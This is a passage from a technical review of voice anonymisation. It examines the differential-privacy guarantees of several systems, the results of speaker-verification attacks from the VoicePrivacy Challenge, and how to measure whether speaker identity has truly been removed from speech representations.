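In a simplified example, a single number between −1 and 1 describes each voice, with Ana at 1 and Ben at −1. The sensitivity is the largest possible difference between two inputs, which here is 2. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise n whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|n|/b), where b is the sensitivity divided by ε. The density of an output y is then e^((|y + 1| − |y − 1|)/b) times as high for Ana as for Ben. The two distances differ by at most 2, so the ratio never exceeds e^(2/b), which equals e^ε.

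With ε = 1, the noise averages 2 in size, which is as wide as the range of voices. With ε = 100, it averages 0.02, so anyone can tell Ana from Ben.

Real speaker embeddings have no fixed range, so engineers impose one by clipping, which shrinks any vector longer than some length U to length U. Two clipped vectors can point in opposite directions and be 2U apart, so the sensitivity is 2U. An engineer who uses U instead adds half the noise required, which in the example would turn a stated privacy budget of 1 into an actual budget of 2.

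No later computation on the noisy number y can weaken the guarantee. If a synthesiser turns y into audio, the audio falls in some set T exactly when y is one of the values that the synthesiser maps into T, and the definition already limits the probability of that set of values. The same argument applies to an attacker's neural network of any size. It fails if the synthesiser also receives something else computed from the original recording. Linear erasure lacks this property, and Krishnan and colleagues found that one more layer of processing could make erased gender readable again.

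Repeated releases weaken the guarantee. If Ana publishes 100 recordings, each with fresh noise and a privacy budget of 1, the budgets add up to 100, and an attacker can average the recordings to cancel much of the noise.

Some systems use Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that this noise does not satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε, because the ratio between two normal densities grows without limit for extreme outputs. Dong and colleagues instead describe the strength of its privacy guarantee with μ, the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation σ. The attacker's task is then at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1.

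Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically not private, because at μ = 3 an attacker can keep both error rates at 7%. The overall μ for repeated releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values, so 100 recordings at μ = 0.1 each give μ = 1. The μ and ε scales differ, so μ = 1 does not give the same guarantee as ε = 1.

### Noise on every slice of speech

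*Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (Shamsabadi, Vauquier and colleagues, 2022) presented the first anonymised speech with a proven limit on speaker information. The method builds on a standard anonymiser of the time, which combined a recording's pitch track and content features with a substitute speaker embedding.

The anonymiser chose the substitute embedding without reference to the speaker, so the embedding revealed nothing about them and its privacy budget was zero. A semi-informed attacker still reached an equal error rate (EER) of 14.6%, so the pitch and content features must have carried the speaker's identity. Classifiers trained on those features confirmed this. Choosing among 921 people, they identified the right speaker 96.8% of the time from the content features and about 38% of the time from pitch.

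Shamsabadi and colleagues then added noise to both. The content features came from a speech recogniser that computed 256 numbers for every hundredth of a second. They rescaled each set so that its absolute values summed to 1, which limits the total difference between any two sets to 2. They then added Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to every number. They trained the recogniser with this noise so that it learned features from which later layers could still recover the words.

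For pitch, they trained one small network to encode the track as values between 0 and 1 and another to rebuild it after noise was added. The training objective rewarded correlation with the original track, which favoured the broad melody of a sentence over small local variations that differ more between speakers. With ε = 1 for each kind of feature, the classifiers' accuracy fell to about 14% for content and 5% for pitch.

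The pitch budget, ε₁, covers a whole utterance, while the content budget, ε₂, covers a single slice. An utterance with K slices therefore has a total budget of ε₁ + K × ε₂. The LibriSpeech utterances in the study averaged 743 slices, or about seven seconds.

| Budget for pitch, and for each slice of content | Total for an average utterance | EER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 14.6% | 5.4% |
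| 100 | 74,400 | 24.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 7,440 | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 744 | 30.0% | 7.8% |

The noise clearly helped, doubling the semi-informed attacker's EER with a modest increase in recognition errors. But the proof doesn't guarantee that improvement, because a privacy budget of 744 permits an EER of practically zero. A stronger attacker might achieve an EER well below 30.0% without contradicting the proof.

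Shamsabadi and colleagues also tried a tighter rule for adding up privacy budgets, which allows a slack of 0.00001 in the probabilities. For 1,000 slices at 0.5 each, this rule lowers the total from 500 to 198. They could not train the recogniser satisfactorily with less than 0.5 per slice.

Better accounting is unlikely to close this gap, because the definition covers every difference between two recordings, including the words. If the whole recording had a privacy budget of 1, a listener could not tell "yes" from "no" with more than 73% confidence. Shamsabadi and colleagues wanted to hide only the speaker, and they acknowledge this mismatch. A system that preserves the words must either use a large budget for them or exclude them from the guarantee.

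Amazon's codec uses these tools without obtaining a guarantee. Tura-Vecino and colleagues clipped its vectors to a length C, correctly took the sensitivity to be 2C, and added Laplace noise with ε = 15 to each slice during training. At 25 slices a second, simple addition gives a budget of 375 per second. The researchers switched the noise off when using the codec, so no formal limit applies to its output. The training noise made speakers harder to link in their tests, but that is an empirical result, like those for adversarial training.

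### Noise on the speaker embedding

*DP-VOXLET* (Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues, 2026) uses a voice converter that splits a recording into a speaker embedding S and content C. The system adds noise to S, leaves C unchanged, and has the converter combine the two into speech, so the guarantee does not cover the words. Since a recording has only one speaker embedding, the privacy budget does not grow with the recording's length.

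Adding noise directly to the 192 or 256 numbers of a typical embedding tends to produce garbled speech, because the converter was not trained on vectors like these. Ngong and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses embeddings into a shorter code and can turn nearby codes back into plausible embeddings. They clip the code to length U, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = U/μ, and limit how extreme each number can be. The decoder then turns the result into an embedding for a voice that need not belong to any real person.

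They proved a guarantee for two speakers whose recordings have the same content C. Whatever the attacker does, the false-reject rate at a false-accept rate of α must be at least

G(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The lowest possible EER is the value of α at which the two error rates are equal:

α = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides, and using the symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − α) = −Φ⁻¹(α), gives

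Φ⁻¹(α) = −Φ⁻¹(α) − μ

so Φ⁻¹(α) = −μ/2, and the lowest possible EER is Φ(−μ/2). The best attacker sets a threshold halfway between the two normal distributions, at a distance of μ/2 from each centre, and is wrong only when the noise crosses it. For μ = 1 the formula gives 30.9%, though Ngong and colleagues put the figure at around 35%.

They tested the system on LibriSpeech with the semi-informed attacker from the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. The table compares their measured EERs with the limit calculated from their formula and with the weaker limit that applies if two clipped codes can be 2U apart.

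| μ | Lowest EER if codes differ by at most U | Lowest EER if codes can differ by 2U | Measured EER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 0% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 37.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 36.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% | 3.4% |

At the three strongest privacy settings, the attacker did better than the stated guarantee allows. At μ = 0.1, the guarantee implies an EER of at least 48.0%, but the measured EER was 41.2%. Ngong and colleagues do not comment on this conflict. If the proof is correct, either the system violates one of its assumptions or the measurement is wrong.

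### Why the measured rate falls below the limit

The clipping step is one likely problem. Ngong and colleagues treat U as the maximum distance between two speakers, but their algorithm only limits each code's length to U. According to *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026), the rule that μ equals sensitivity divided by σ also holds for vectors. If two codes can point in opposite directions, the sensitivity is 2U, so the true μ is twice the stated μ. The lowest possible EER is then Φ(−μ), where μ is the stated value. Shamsabadi and colleagues, Tura-Vecino and colleagues, and Tsaprazlis and colleagues use the doubled distance for their clipped or rescaled vectors.

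This correction lowers the limit at μ = 0.5 to 30.9%, which resolves the conflict there. The measured EER is still about 3 points below the limit at μ = 0.2 and nearly 5 points below it at μ = 0.1.

The proof also assumes that C contains no information about who is speaking. Ngong and colleagues state this assumption, say it is impossible to prove, and accept that a leak through C could let an attacker identify the speaker. They argue that their results suggest such leakage is minimal, but the comparison with the limit suggests that it is not.

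At μ = 0.1, the noise added to each number in the code has a standard deviation ten times the code's maximum length. S can therefore retain very little about the voice, yet the attacker still did clearly better than chance. Shamsabadi and colleagues' starting system had a more extreme version of the same weakness, with an EER of 14.6% even though its substitute embedding revealed nothing. They used different content features, so the size of their leak does not carry over to DP-VOXLET, but it shows how much information can bypass a perfectly private embedding.

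The benchmark also differs from the proof because its speakers read different passages, whereas the guarantee compares two people who say the same thing. A verifier may pick up on the text, the reader's intonation or, if the converter passes it through, background noise. All of these reach the output without going through the noisy embedding.

Chance may explain part of the gap, since each figure comes from a single round of noise on a test with few speakers. The attacker's enrolment recordings can't explain it, because the limit holds even against someone who knows the speaker's voice perfectly. Ngong and colleagues could settle most of the question by giving the converter the same embedding for every recording and running the attack again. If the EER were still further below 50% than chance would explain, information about the speaker would be leaking outside the embedding.

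The DP-VOXLET paper understates the earlier system's performance, giving its highest EER as less than 20%, when Shamsabadi and colleagues reported 30.0%. DP-VOXLET still has a higher EER and a lower word error rate, although the two teams used different speaker verifiers and speech recognisers.

### Budgets in the thousands

Tsaprazlis and colleagues removed most of the ways for speaker information to bypass the embedding. They transcribed each recording with Whisper and had a synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, read the transcript aloud in the voice described by an embedding, so the synthesiser never received the original pitch and timing. They also had to disable an optional input that gives the synthesiser encoded audio from the reference recording. When it was on, that audio largely determined the voice, and adding noise to the embedding had little effect.

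The noise method clips the embedding to a maximum length of 18.5, so the sensitivity is 37, and adds Laplace noise in a random direction. Because the embedding has 2,048 numbers, the noise has an average length of 2,048 × 37/ε. With a privacy budget of ε = 1, that is about 75,800, or roughly 4,100 times the embedding's maximum length. The noise and the embedding are about equally strong only when ε reaches 4,700.

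The EER stayed flat for budgets below about 2,600 and started to fall above that. Tsaprazlis and colleagues treat this turning point as the best setting because it uses the least noise that still gives the full effect. They suggest that further noise only makes the synthesiser malfunction, producing generic speech that often runs to the maximum length. That explanation fits poorly with their other results, because word error rates stayed between 2% and 6% at every budget and estimated naturalness hardly changed.

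Even at the best setting, some people remained easy to identify. With a privacy budget near 2,500, a lazy-informed attacker correctly matched 20–30% of same-speaker pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. This was not visible in the average error rate, which was approaching chance.

The attacker got these results when both recordings had the same transcript, and it did worse when the transcripts differed. At a privacy budget of 1,500, it accepted about 9% of same-speaker pairs with matching transcripts and 1.6% of those with different transcripts. The same-transcript test is deliberately severe, and its same-speaker pairs can include the same original recording on both sides, so ordinary attackers would probably do worse.

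Adding more noise did not always remove the remaining speaker information. In a variant that added noise to each number separately, the lazy-informed attacker's EER in the matching test levelled off at about 40% with one enrolment recording and 34% with five. The remaining leak probably bypasses the noisy embedding, but Tsaprazlis and colleagues do not identify its source.

Assuming a smaller sensitivity would lower the calculated privacy budget without changing the audio. In VCTK, the collection they anonymised, no two embeddings were more than 7.18 apart, but they assumed a sensitivity of 37. Using 7.18 would reduce the budget from ε = 2,600 to about 505 for the same noise. That is still far too large to give meaningful privacy, and the guarantee would no longer cover a voice outside the observed range.

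Another version of the definition, metric differential privacy, lets the permitted ratio grow with the distance between two voices. It needs less noise but gives the weakest protection to people with unusual voices, who are already the easiest to link. Tsaprazlis and colleagues rejected it for that reason.

### Drawing somebody else's voice

The second method replaces the speaker's embedding with one from a public pool of 527 donors, none of whom are among the people it protects. It picks the donor at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the cosine similarity between the donor's embedding and the speaker's, and λ = ε/4. This is the exponential mechanism, a standard way to make a private choice from a list.

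The factor of 4 follows from the range of the scores. Changing the speaker can move a donor's score by at most 2, from −1 to 1, which multiplies that donor's weight by at most e^(2λ). It can also shrink the total weight of all the donors by a factor of up to e^(2λ). A donor's probability is its weight divided by the total, so it can rise by a factor of at most e^(4λ), which equals e^ε. This bound doesn't depend on the number of values in an embedding. The synthesiser always receives a real person's embedding.

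With a new donor for every utterance, the EER stayed at chance up to a budget of about 100. At much larger budgets, it fell to about 26% when transcripts matched and 36% when they did not. The true-positive rate stayed at chance at every budget, even at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. At the largest budgets, only 18 of the 527 donors were drawn. Many people therefore shared the same few voices, and an attacker could not confidently identify any of them.

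This result is much better than the noise method's, but at small budgets the speaker's own voice has almost no influence on it. With ε = 1, λ is 0.25. Even if one donor scored 1 and another scored −1, the first would be only e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely to be drawn. Tsaprazlis and colleagues measured how closely the chosen voice resembled the original, using a pool enlarged to 100,000 by blending donors' embeddings. The middle column is calculated from their formula.

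| Budget ε | How much likelier a donor scoring 0.8 is than one scoring 0 | Average similarity to the original voice |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 1 time | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1.2 times | not reported |
| 10 | 7.4 times | 0.216 |
| 50 | about 22,000 times | 0.665 |
| 500 | about 10⁴³ times | 0.810 |
| Always the nearest donor | – | 0.824 |

Drawing the output voice uniformly at random uses no privacy budget, because the voice has the same distribution whoever was speaking. A larger budget makes the output sound more like the original speaker, which someone who only wants anonymity has little reason to want. The strong guarantee at small budgets therefore comes almost entirely from replacing the speaker's information rather than editing it.

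Picking randomly from a set of known speakers satisfies the definition given by Ngong and colleagues if the pick ignores the source, although they write that it does not. Under their assumption about content, the two output distributions would be identical, which corresponds to μ = 0, a stronger guarantee than any amount of noise can give.

The ban on using the source has to be strict. If an engineer matched donors to speakers by sex to make the output sound more natural, the donor's sex would reveal the speaker's. The guarantee would fail completely, because some outputs would be possible for one speaker and impossible for another.

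Replacement discards the speaker's intonation, stress and rhythm and adds transcription errors, which is why Shamsabadi and colleagues rejected a similar design they had considered. With a nearly uniform draw, the output is in effect a transcript read aloud in an unrelated voice. Modern components reduce the errors, and pool selection kept the word error rate below 8%, but the synthesiser cannot restore a delivery it never received. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that emotion recognition stayed about the same at all privacy budgets under pool selection, but at small budgets almost any remaining emotion must come from the words or the synthesiser's reading of them.

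### One donor for each speaker

Drawing a new donor for each recording uses up more of the speaker's privacy budget every time. Tsaprazlis and colleagues avoid this by drawing one donor per speaker and reusing it. The bound on total privacy loss then stays at ε however many recordings the speaker releases, and each speaker keeps a consistent voice.

The method needs a label from outside the audio to show which recordings come from the same speaker, and the table matching speakers to donors must stay secret. Reusing a donor also makes a speaker's released recordings easy to link, since they all have the same voice. If one recording reveals the speaker's name, the others can be traced to that person too. The tests did not cover this risk, because their attacker drew separate donors for the enrolment recordings.

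In those tests, the EER stayed near 50% even with a budget of 2,500. Drawing the donor only once explains why additional enrolment recordings did not help the attacker, but not why such a large budget caused no leak. At that budget the draw strongly favours the donors nearest to the speaker, so an attacker who ran the software on another recording of the same person should often have received the same donor. The result at large budgets may therefore depend on how the test assigned donors, so relying on small budgets is safer.

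### What stays exposed

Neither embedding-based guarantee covers the words spoken. A caller who gives her name or employer can still be identified, and her habits of wording remain. Tsaprazlis and colleagues leave the transcript unchanged and do not consider an attacker who reads it. They also did not test a semi-informed attacker. The formal limit on the embedding still holds against such an attacker, but the error rates they measured might not.

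The guarantee also does not cover any other signal that reaches the synthesiser from the original recording. In DP-VOXLET, everything in C is outside the guarantee. Shamsabadi and colleagues added noise to both pitch and content but kept each utterance's length and the positions of its voiced and unvoiced sounds, so rhythm and duration could still leak. They acknowledge that speaking rate may reveal something about the speaker.

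The donors in a pool have no protection either. Their real voices are used to speak other people's words, which they may not have agreed to. Tsaprazlis and colleagues suggest using synthetic voices where a collection's licence does not allow this.

None of these systems offers a practical guarantee for the vectors inside an encoder such as HuBERT or WavLM. Those vectors mix the words with the voice, so there is no separate speaker embedding to replace. Adding noise to each vector would bring back the problem that Shamsabadi and colleagues met, because the privacy budgets add up. At 50 vectors a second, a budget of 1 per vector totals 500 for ten seconds of speech.

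## What do stronger attackers recover from anonymised speech?

Most voice anonymisers have no formal privacy guarantee, so the only evidence that they work is failed attacks. Released audio is the best-tested case because the VoicePrivacy Challenge gives every team the same recordings and a standard attacker to defend against.

### What an anonymiser passes on

A typical anonymiser keeps a recording's content features and pitch track, swaps in the speaker embedding of a different person (the target voice), and uses a vocoder to turn the three into audio. B5, the strongest of the organisers' example systems in 2024, takes its content features from a speech recogniser and rounds those for each slice of audio to the nearest of 48 stored vectors (vector quantisation). Each slice can then carry at most log₂ 48, or about 5.6, bits, which leaves little room for details of the voice. But the many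 slices in a sentence can together carry enough information to identify the speaker, since 14 bits can single out one person in 16,000.

Other systems differ mainly in how they represent the words. B3 uses a phonetic transcript with the original timing and a modified pitch, and B4 uses the tokens of a neural codec.

### Attacks up to 2025

In the first VoicePrivacy Challenge, in 2020, anonymised speech looked safe from ignorant attackers, who compared it with natural recordings. Tomashenko and colleagues also tested attackers who anonymised their reference recordings, and the protection fell. By 2024, anonymising the references alone gave attackers little advantage. Against the anonymisation system B5, the standard verifier had an equal error rate (EER) of 49.1% with natural references and 48.7% with anonymised ones. Retraining the verifier on B5's output lowered the EER to 34.3%.

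That retrained verifier was still a fairly weak attacker, so the organisers ran a contest to find better ones. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, April 2025) reports the results. Attackers targeted B3, B4, B5 and four systems that teams had entered in 2024. They received about 104,000 training utterances from 921 people, in both natural and anonymised form. Eleven teams submitted attacks.

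The best attack on six of the seven systems adapted a large verifier, already trained on natural speech, to the anonymised speech by training a small number of added weights. A different team did best against the remaining system, T8-5. *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024) describes that team's method, which trains the verifier on natural and anonymised recordings together so that it can learn how a voice relates to its anonymised version. The method also blanks out random stretches of time and frequency to reduce the verifier's reliance on any single cue.

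The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% in relative terms. On B5, the two leading teams cut it from 34% to about 27% and 25%. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overestimated the best anonymisers, but that the anonymisers still gave moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. The VoicePrivacy Challenge organisers released a longer overview, *Privacy Attacks on Voice Anonymization Systems*, in March 2026.

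Even that moderate protection did not hold when Bakari and colleagues attacked the same seven systems in August 2025 with verifiers built on WavLM. One verifier was trained on natural speech, then retrained on each anonymiser's output. Another was their verifier for rhythm, accent and other cues besides timbre, which they did not retrain. The table gives the EER for each attacker.

| System | What carries the words | Standard attacker, retrained | WavLM attacker, retrained | Rhythm-and-accent attacker, not retrained |
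|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | Phonetic transcript with timing | 27.3% | 17.5% | 28.1% |
| B4 | Codec tokens | 30.3% | 14.5% | 30.7% |
| B5 | Quantised recogniser features | 34.3% | 22.5% | 38.3% |
| T12-5 | As B5, with smoothed pitch | 33.2% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
| T25-1 | As B5, with style from other speakers | 39.8% | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| T8-5 | Transcript or converted WavLM vectors, at random | 40.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
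| T10-2 | Codec that separates words, speaker and emotion | 40.8% | 32.2% | 14.4% |

Taking the better of the two WavLM attackers for each system, none of the seven has an EER above 25%.

T10-2 was among the safest systems against the standard attacker, and the retrained WavLM attacker did worse against it than against any other system. But the attacker that relied on rhythm and similar cues reached an EER of 14.4% without any training on T10-2's output, which is evidence against Bakari and colleagues' suggestion that T10-2 may be particularly good at hiding those cues. Retraining made a closely related version of that attacker worse, raising its EER from 22.1% to 29.2%. Something in the anonymised training data seems to have led it away from useful cues. Here, an attacker that had not retrained did far better than the semi-informed attacker, which does retrain and is supposed to be the strongest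 of the standard three.

All of these rates are for attacks on a single anonymised recording. Using B3 and B5, Dufour and colleagues tested attacks that average the embeddings of several recordings from the same person. They ran 55 searches for each person, in pools of 21 to 22,024 candidates. For most speakers, the searches almost never succeeded with one recording, but all 55 succeeded with five.

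### Verifiers that learn the wrong voice

Part of the explanation is that the standard verifier was small and poorly trained. Bakari and colleagues found that it did not converge properly with the official settings. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) checks published work for the same problem and reports that the worst case overstated privacy by 74% in relative terms.

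Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, traced one such failure to its cause. Their anonymiser, private kNN-VC, replaces each of a speaker's WavLM vectors with similar vectors from a target speaker and partly changes how long each sound lasts. They chose targets of the same sex as the speaker, which reveals the speaker's sex to the attacker, so the EER should have been lower than with targets of either sex. The standard evaluation instead put it well above that figure, close to 50%. A verifier twice as wide, tested on the same recordings, gave an EER of 22.4%, and 17.0% for a milder setting of the anonymiser.

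To examine what the wider verifier had learned, they attached two classifiers to its embeddings during training, one to identify the original speaker and one to identify the target voice. With same-sex targets, the speaker classifier was wrong 87.8% of the time and the target classifier only 8.4%, although the verifier had never received target labels. Identifying the target is easier because there were far fewer targets than original speakers, but the verifier was clearly storing a lot of information about the target voice, which was useless for the attack.

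Franzreb and colleagues corrected this with a gradient-reversal layer, a method also used to hide speakers, which removed the target voice from the attacker's embeddings. For same-sex targets, the EER fell from 17.4% to 13.9% on B5 and from 17.4% to 15.9% on private kNN-VC. For targets drawn from both sexes, the layer did not clearly improve the attack.

The same weakness may explain why Srivastava and colleagues' semi-informed attacker did so badly when each training speaker had one fixed target voice. A verifier can succeed in training just by recognising those target voices, which doesn't help it with new speakers.

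### One target voice or many

An anonymiser can give every speaker the same target voice or draw a new one for each recording. In *Pinhole Effect on Linkability and Dispersion in Speaker Anonymization*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both options on B5 and on a variant that uses speaker embeddings.

| | One voice for everybody | New voice for each recording |
|---|---|---|
| B5, anonymised references | 32.2% | 34.2% |
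| Variant, anonymised references | 33.9% | 36.0% |
| B5, natural references | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| Variant, natural references | 48.5% | 48.7% |

Drawing a new target voice for each recording raised the EER by about two points when the attacker anonymised the references, but made no significant difference when the references were natural. Lee and colleagues suggest that some trace of the original speaker always gets through. If everyone has the same target voice, that trace is the main thing that varies between recordings, so recordings of one person cluster together. If the target changes each time, the differences between targets partly mask the trace.

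The two-point effect is statistically significant but small compared with that of a better attacker, which lowered B5's EER by about 12 points. It was also measured with the standard verifier, and a verifier whose scores are easily skewed by target voices would do worse when there are more of them. A stronger attacker might recover some of the two points, although Franzreb and colleagues' correction did not help when the targets were random.

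### Rhythm, timing and accent

The other reason for the falling error rates is that most anonymisers leave much of a speaker's rhythm and accent in place. In a fairly clean test, Bakari and colleagues trained two WavLM verifiers on the same collections of celebrity interviews, one with the natural recordings and the other with the timbre-converted versions. Neither trained on B4's output. When the attacker anonymised the references, the verifier trained on natural speech had an EER of 44.5% on B4, and the one trained on converted speech had an EER of 32.0%. The rhythm and accent cues were in the audio in both cases, but a verifier trained on natural speech learns to rely little on them because timbre is much easier to use.

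Bakari and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from rhythm and how much from accent or intonation. Some of the original timbre may also have survived the conversion. Accent certainly gets through anonymisers, since Tsaprazlis and colleagues recovered it almost perfectly.

Timing is easier to isolate because an engineer can replace it. In 2026 the group built an anonymiser that does this, which Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues describe in *Joint Timbral and Non-Timbral Speaker Anonymisation*. It assigns each 20-millisecond slice of speech to one of 200 units, which are clusters of HuBERT vectors. It then collapses repeated units, so that a sequence such as 20, 20, 20, 11, 25, 25 becomes 20, 11, 25, which removes how long each sound lasted. A second network predicts new durations, and a vocoder produces the audio in a target voice.

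The vocoder takes an ordinary speaker embedding of the target in one version and an embedding of the target's rhythm and style in the other. The table compares both versions with original and predicted timing. The attacker is the WavLM verifier that relies on rhythm and accent.

| System | EER, attacker not retrained | EER, attacker retrained | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style embedding, original timing | 33.6% | 22.6% | 4.5% |
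| Style embedding, new timing | 42.3% | 24.6% | 7.4% |
| Speaker embedding, original timing | 33.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| Speaker embedding, new timing | 42.4% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| B5, for comparison | 42.0% | 23.2% | 4.4% |

The paper's main claim, that new timing raises the EER by 6 to 9 points, holds for attackers who do not retrain. Against a retrained attacker, the gain was 9 points in the weaker version and only 2 in the better one. Against that attacker, the best version with new timing was barely safer than B5, which leaves timing unchanged, and it caused about 70% more word errors. Duration is therefore one of several leaks, along with the order of the units, which still reflects how a person pronounces each word, and the words themselves, which are unchanged.

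Words can identify a speaker too, especially in tests built from audiobooks, where two recordings of one reader may come from the same book. *You Are What You Say* (2025) turns the text model BERT into a speaker verifier that uses only the transcript, so no change to the voice can stop this attack. *VoxATtack* (2025) combines the transcript with the audio.

### The 2026 challenge

For the 2026 VoicePrivacy Challenge, the organisers switched to their stronger attacker, which is also built on WavLM and was pretrained on voice-converted speech. They also began to include comparisons between men and women. Miao and colleagues report the stronger attacker's results for the older example systems. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests both attackers on its own anonymiser, which disguises speech live with a half-second delay.

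| System | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.3% |
| LiveAnon | 32.3% | 18.0% |

LiveAnon would have met the 30% privacy threshold in 2024, but in 2026 it falls short of 20%. Kim and colleagues caution that the two columns are not directly comparable. For example, if an anonymiser reveals the speaker's sex, comparisons between men and women are easy to reject, which lowers the EER even if the attacker is unchanged. This probably explains little of the drop, because Bakari and colleagues' retrained WavLM attacker had already reached EERs of 17.5%, 14.5% and 22.5% on B3, B4 and B5 in a 2024-style evaluation.

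The 2026 figures for the three example systems may still be slightly too high. After receiving the entries, the organisers fixed a bug in how the attacker normalised its embeddings and updated the list of comparisons. *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that EERs in the English track then fell by about 2.5 points on average.

Schneider and colleagues' own entry shows how hard it can be to gain privacy by giving up intelligibility. They trained a vocoder to produce any sound from which wav2vec 2.0 would compute the same content features as from the original speech. The output sounds robotic, but a speech recogniser's word error rate was only 2.5%, compared with 1.8% for untouched speech. The equal error rate (EER) for speaker verification was between 10% and 20%. Cutting the number of stored vectors from 65,536 to 2,048 raised the word error rate to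 about 11% but left the EER in the same range. They then added a speaker adversary, which raised the word error rate to 60% even when it contributed less than 4% of the total training loss, and to nearly 100% at higher weights.

A second track of the challenge covers French, Spanish, German and English. Two of its example systems provide a large test of prosody (pitch, loudness and timing). Both transcribe the speech and synthesise it again in an artificial voice, but one copies the original prosody and the other generates it from the text.

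| Average over four languages | Untouched speech | Original prosody | Invented prosody |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER | 5.5% | 11.8% | 40.5% |
| Word error rate | 5.7% | 31.0% | 22.0% |
| Emotion recognition (chance is 25%) | 78.9% | 29.0% | 24.8% |

Generating new prosody hid speakers far better and made the words easier to recognise. Emotion recognition fell to chance, but the other system had also preserved very little emotion.

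The average also combines very different results across languages. With invented prosody, the EER was 46% to 47% in French, Spanish and German but only 22.7% in English. Miao and colleagues do not explain the gap. The voice-converted speech used to prepare the attacker came from English audiobooks, so the attacker may be weaker in the other three languages, in which case the near-perfect scores there somewhat overstate the protection. The synthesiser also garbled fewer words in English, which would help an attacker that uses wording to identify speakers.

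### From audio back to edited vectors

A successful attack on audio can also prove that the vectors inside an encoder reveal the speaker. If a vocoder computes the audio from a set of vectors and nothing else from the original recording, anyone who has the vectors can run the vocoder and repeat the attack. The vectors therefore reveal the speaker at least as well as the audio does. They may reveal more, because the vocoder may discard traces of the speaker.

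The original kNN-VC, on which private kNN-VC builds, replaces every WavLM vector in a recording with the average of the four most similar vectors from a target speaker. This is a more drastic edit than deleting a subspace, since nothing in the new vectors comes directly from the original speaker's voice. Yet Bakari and colleagues linked the resulting audio to the original speakers with an EER of 5.9%. The identifying information must remain in which of the target's vectors the system picks, their order, and how long each lasts. An edit can therefore remove identity from each individual vector and still leave a sequence that identifies the speaker.

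LEACE, Eta-WavLM and the sparse autoencoders all have this weakness, at least in principle. Each replaces every original vector with one edited vector, which leaves the length of every sound unchanged. LEACE also barely affected phone recognition, so an attacker could identify the phones from the edited vectors and measure how long each one lasts. The tests of these edits would mostly have missed this attack, because their speaker probes typically used a single slice or an average over the utterance.

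When an engineer only deletes information, there is no target voice to choose, so that choice cannot weaken a verifier trained on the edited vectors. This removes one cause of overstated privacy, but privacy can still be overstated if the verifier is too small or badly trained.

The error rates themselves do not carry over, and a probe's accuracy on the vectors is a poor predictor of how well the audio hides the speaker. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to identify 40 speakers from the content features of LiveAnon and of an earlier live anonymiser. The probes were right 28.8% of the time for LiveAnon and 32.5% for the earlier system, so the two sets of features seemed to reveal about as much. Against the 2024 attacker, with the same kind of fixed target voice for both systems, the finished audio had an EER of 32.3% for LiveAnon and 15.9% for the earlier system.

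## How could anyone verify that identity is gone and not hidden?

If an attack names speakers from edited vectors far more often than chance, and does so by recognising the voice and not the microphone, the vectors still identify the speakers. A failed attack does not prove that identity is gone, because another attack might succeed. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) therefore defines a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. Nobody can run every attack, so apart from sampling error, a measured error rate can only overstate privacy.

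### Information that exists and information that a probe can use

Mutual information measures how much the vectors Z reveal about the speaker Y to an ideal observer:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the speaker, in bits, before observing the vectors, and H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty left afterward. With two equally likely speakers, H(Y) is one bit. Identity is gone in the strictest sense if I(Y;Z) is zero, because the vectors then have the same distribution whoever is speaking, and no attacker can use them to do better than guess.

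Mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of numbers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with a chosen family V of classifiers, such as all linear ones:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any classifier in V can reach over all recordings, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right speaker. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for classifiers that ignore the vectors. If V contains every possible classifier, usable information equals mutual information.

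For a simple family of probes, such as linear ones, the error in estimating how much speaker information they can extract typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. A tester can therefore measure this amount accurately for linear probes, but privacy depends on what every possible attacker can extract.

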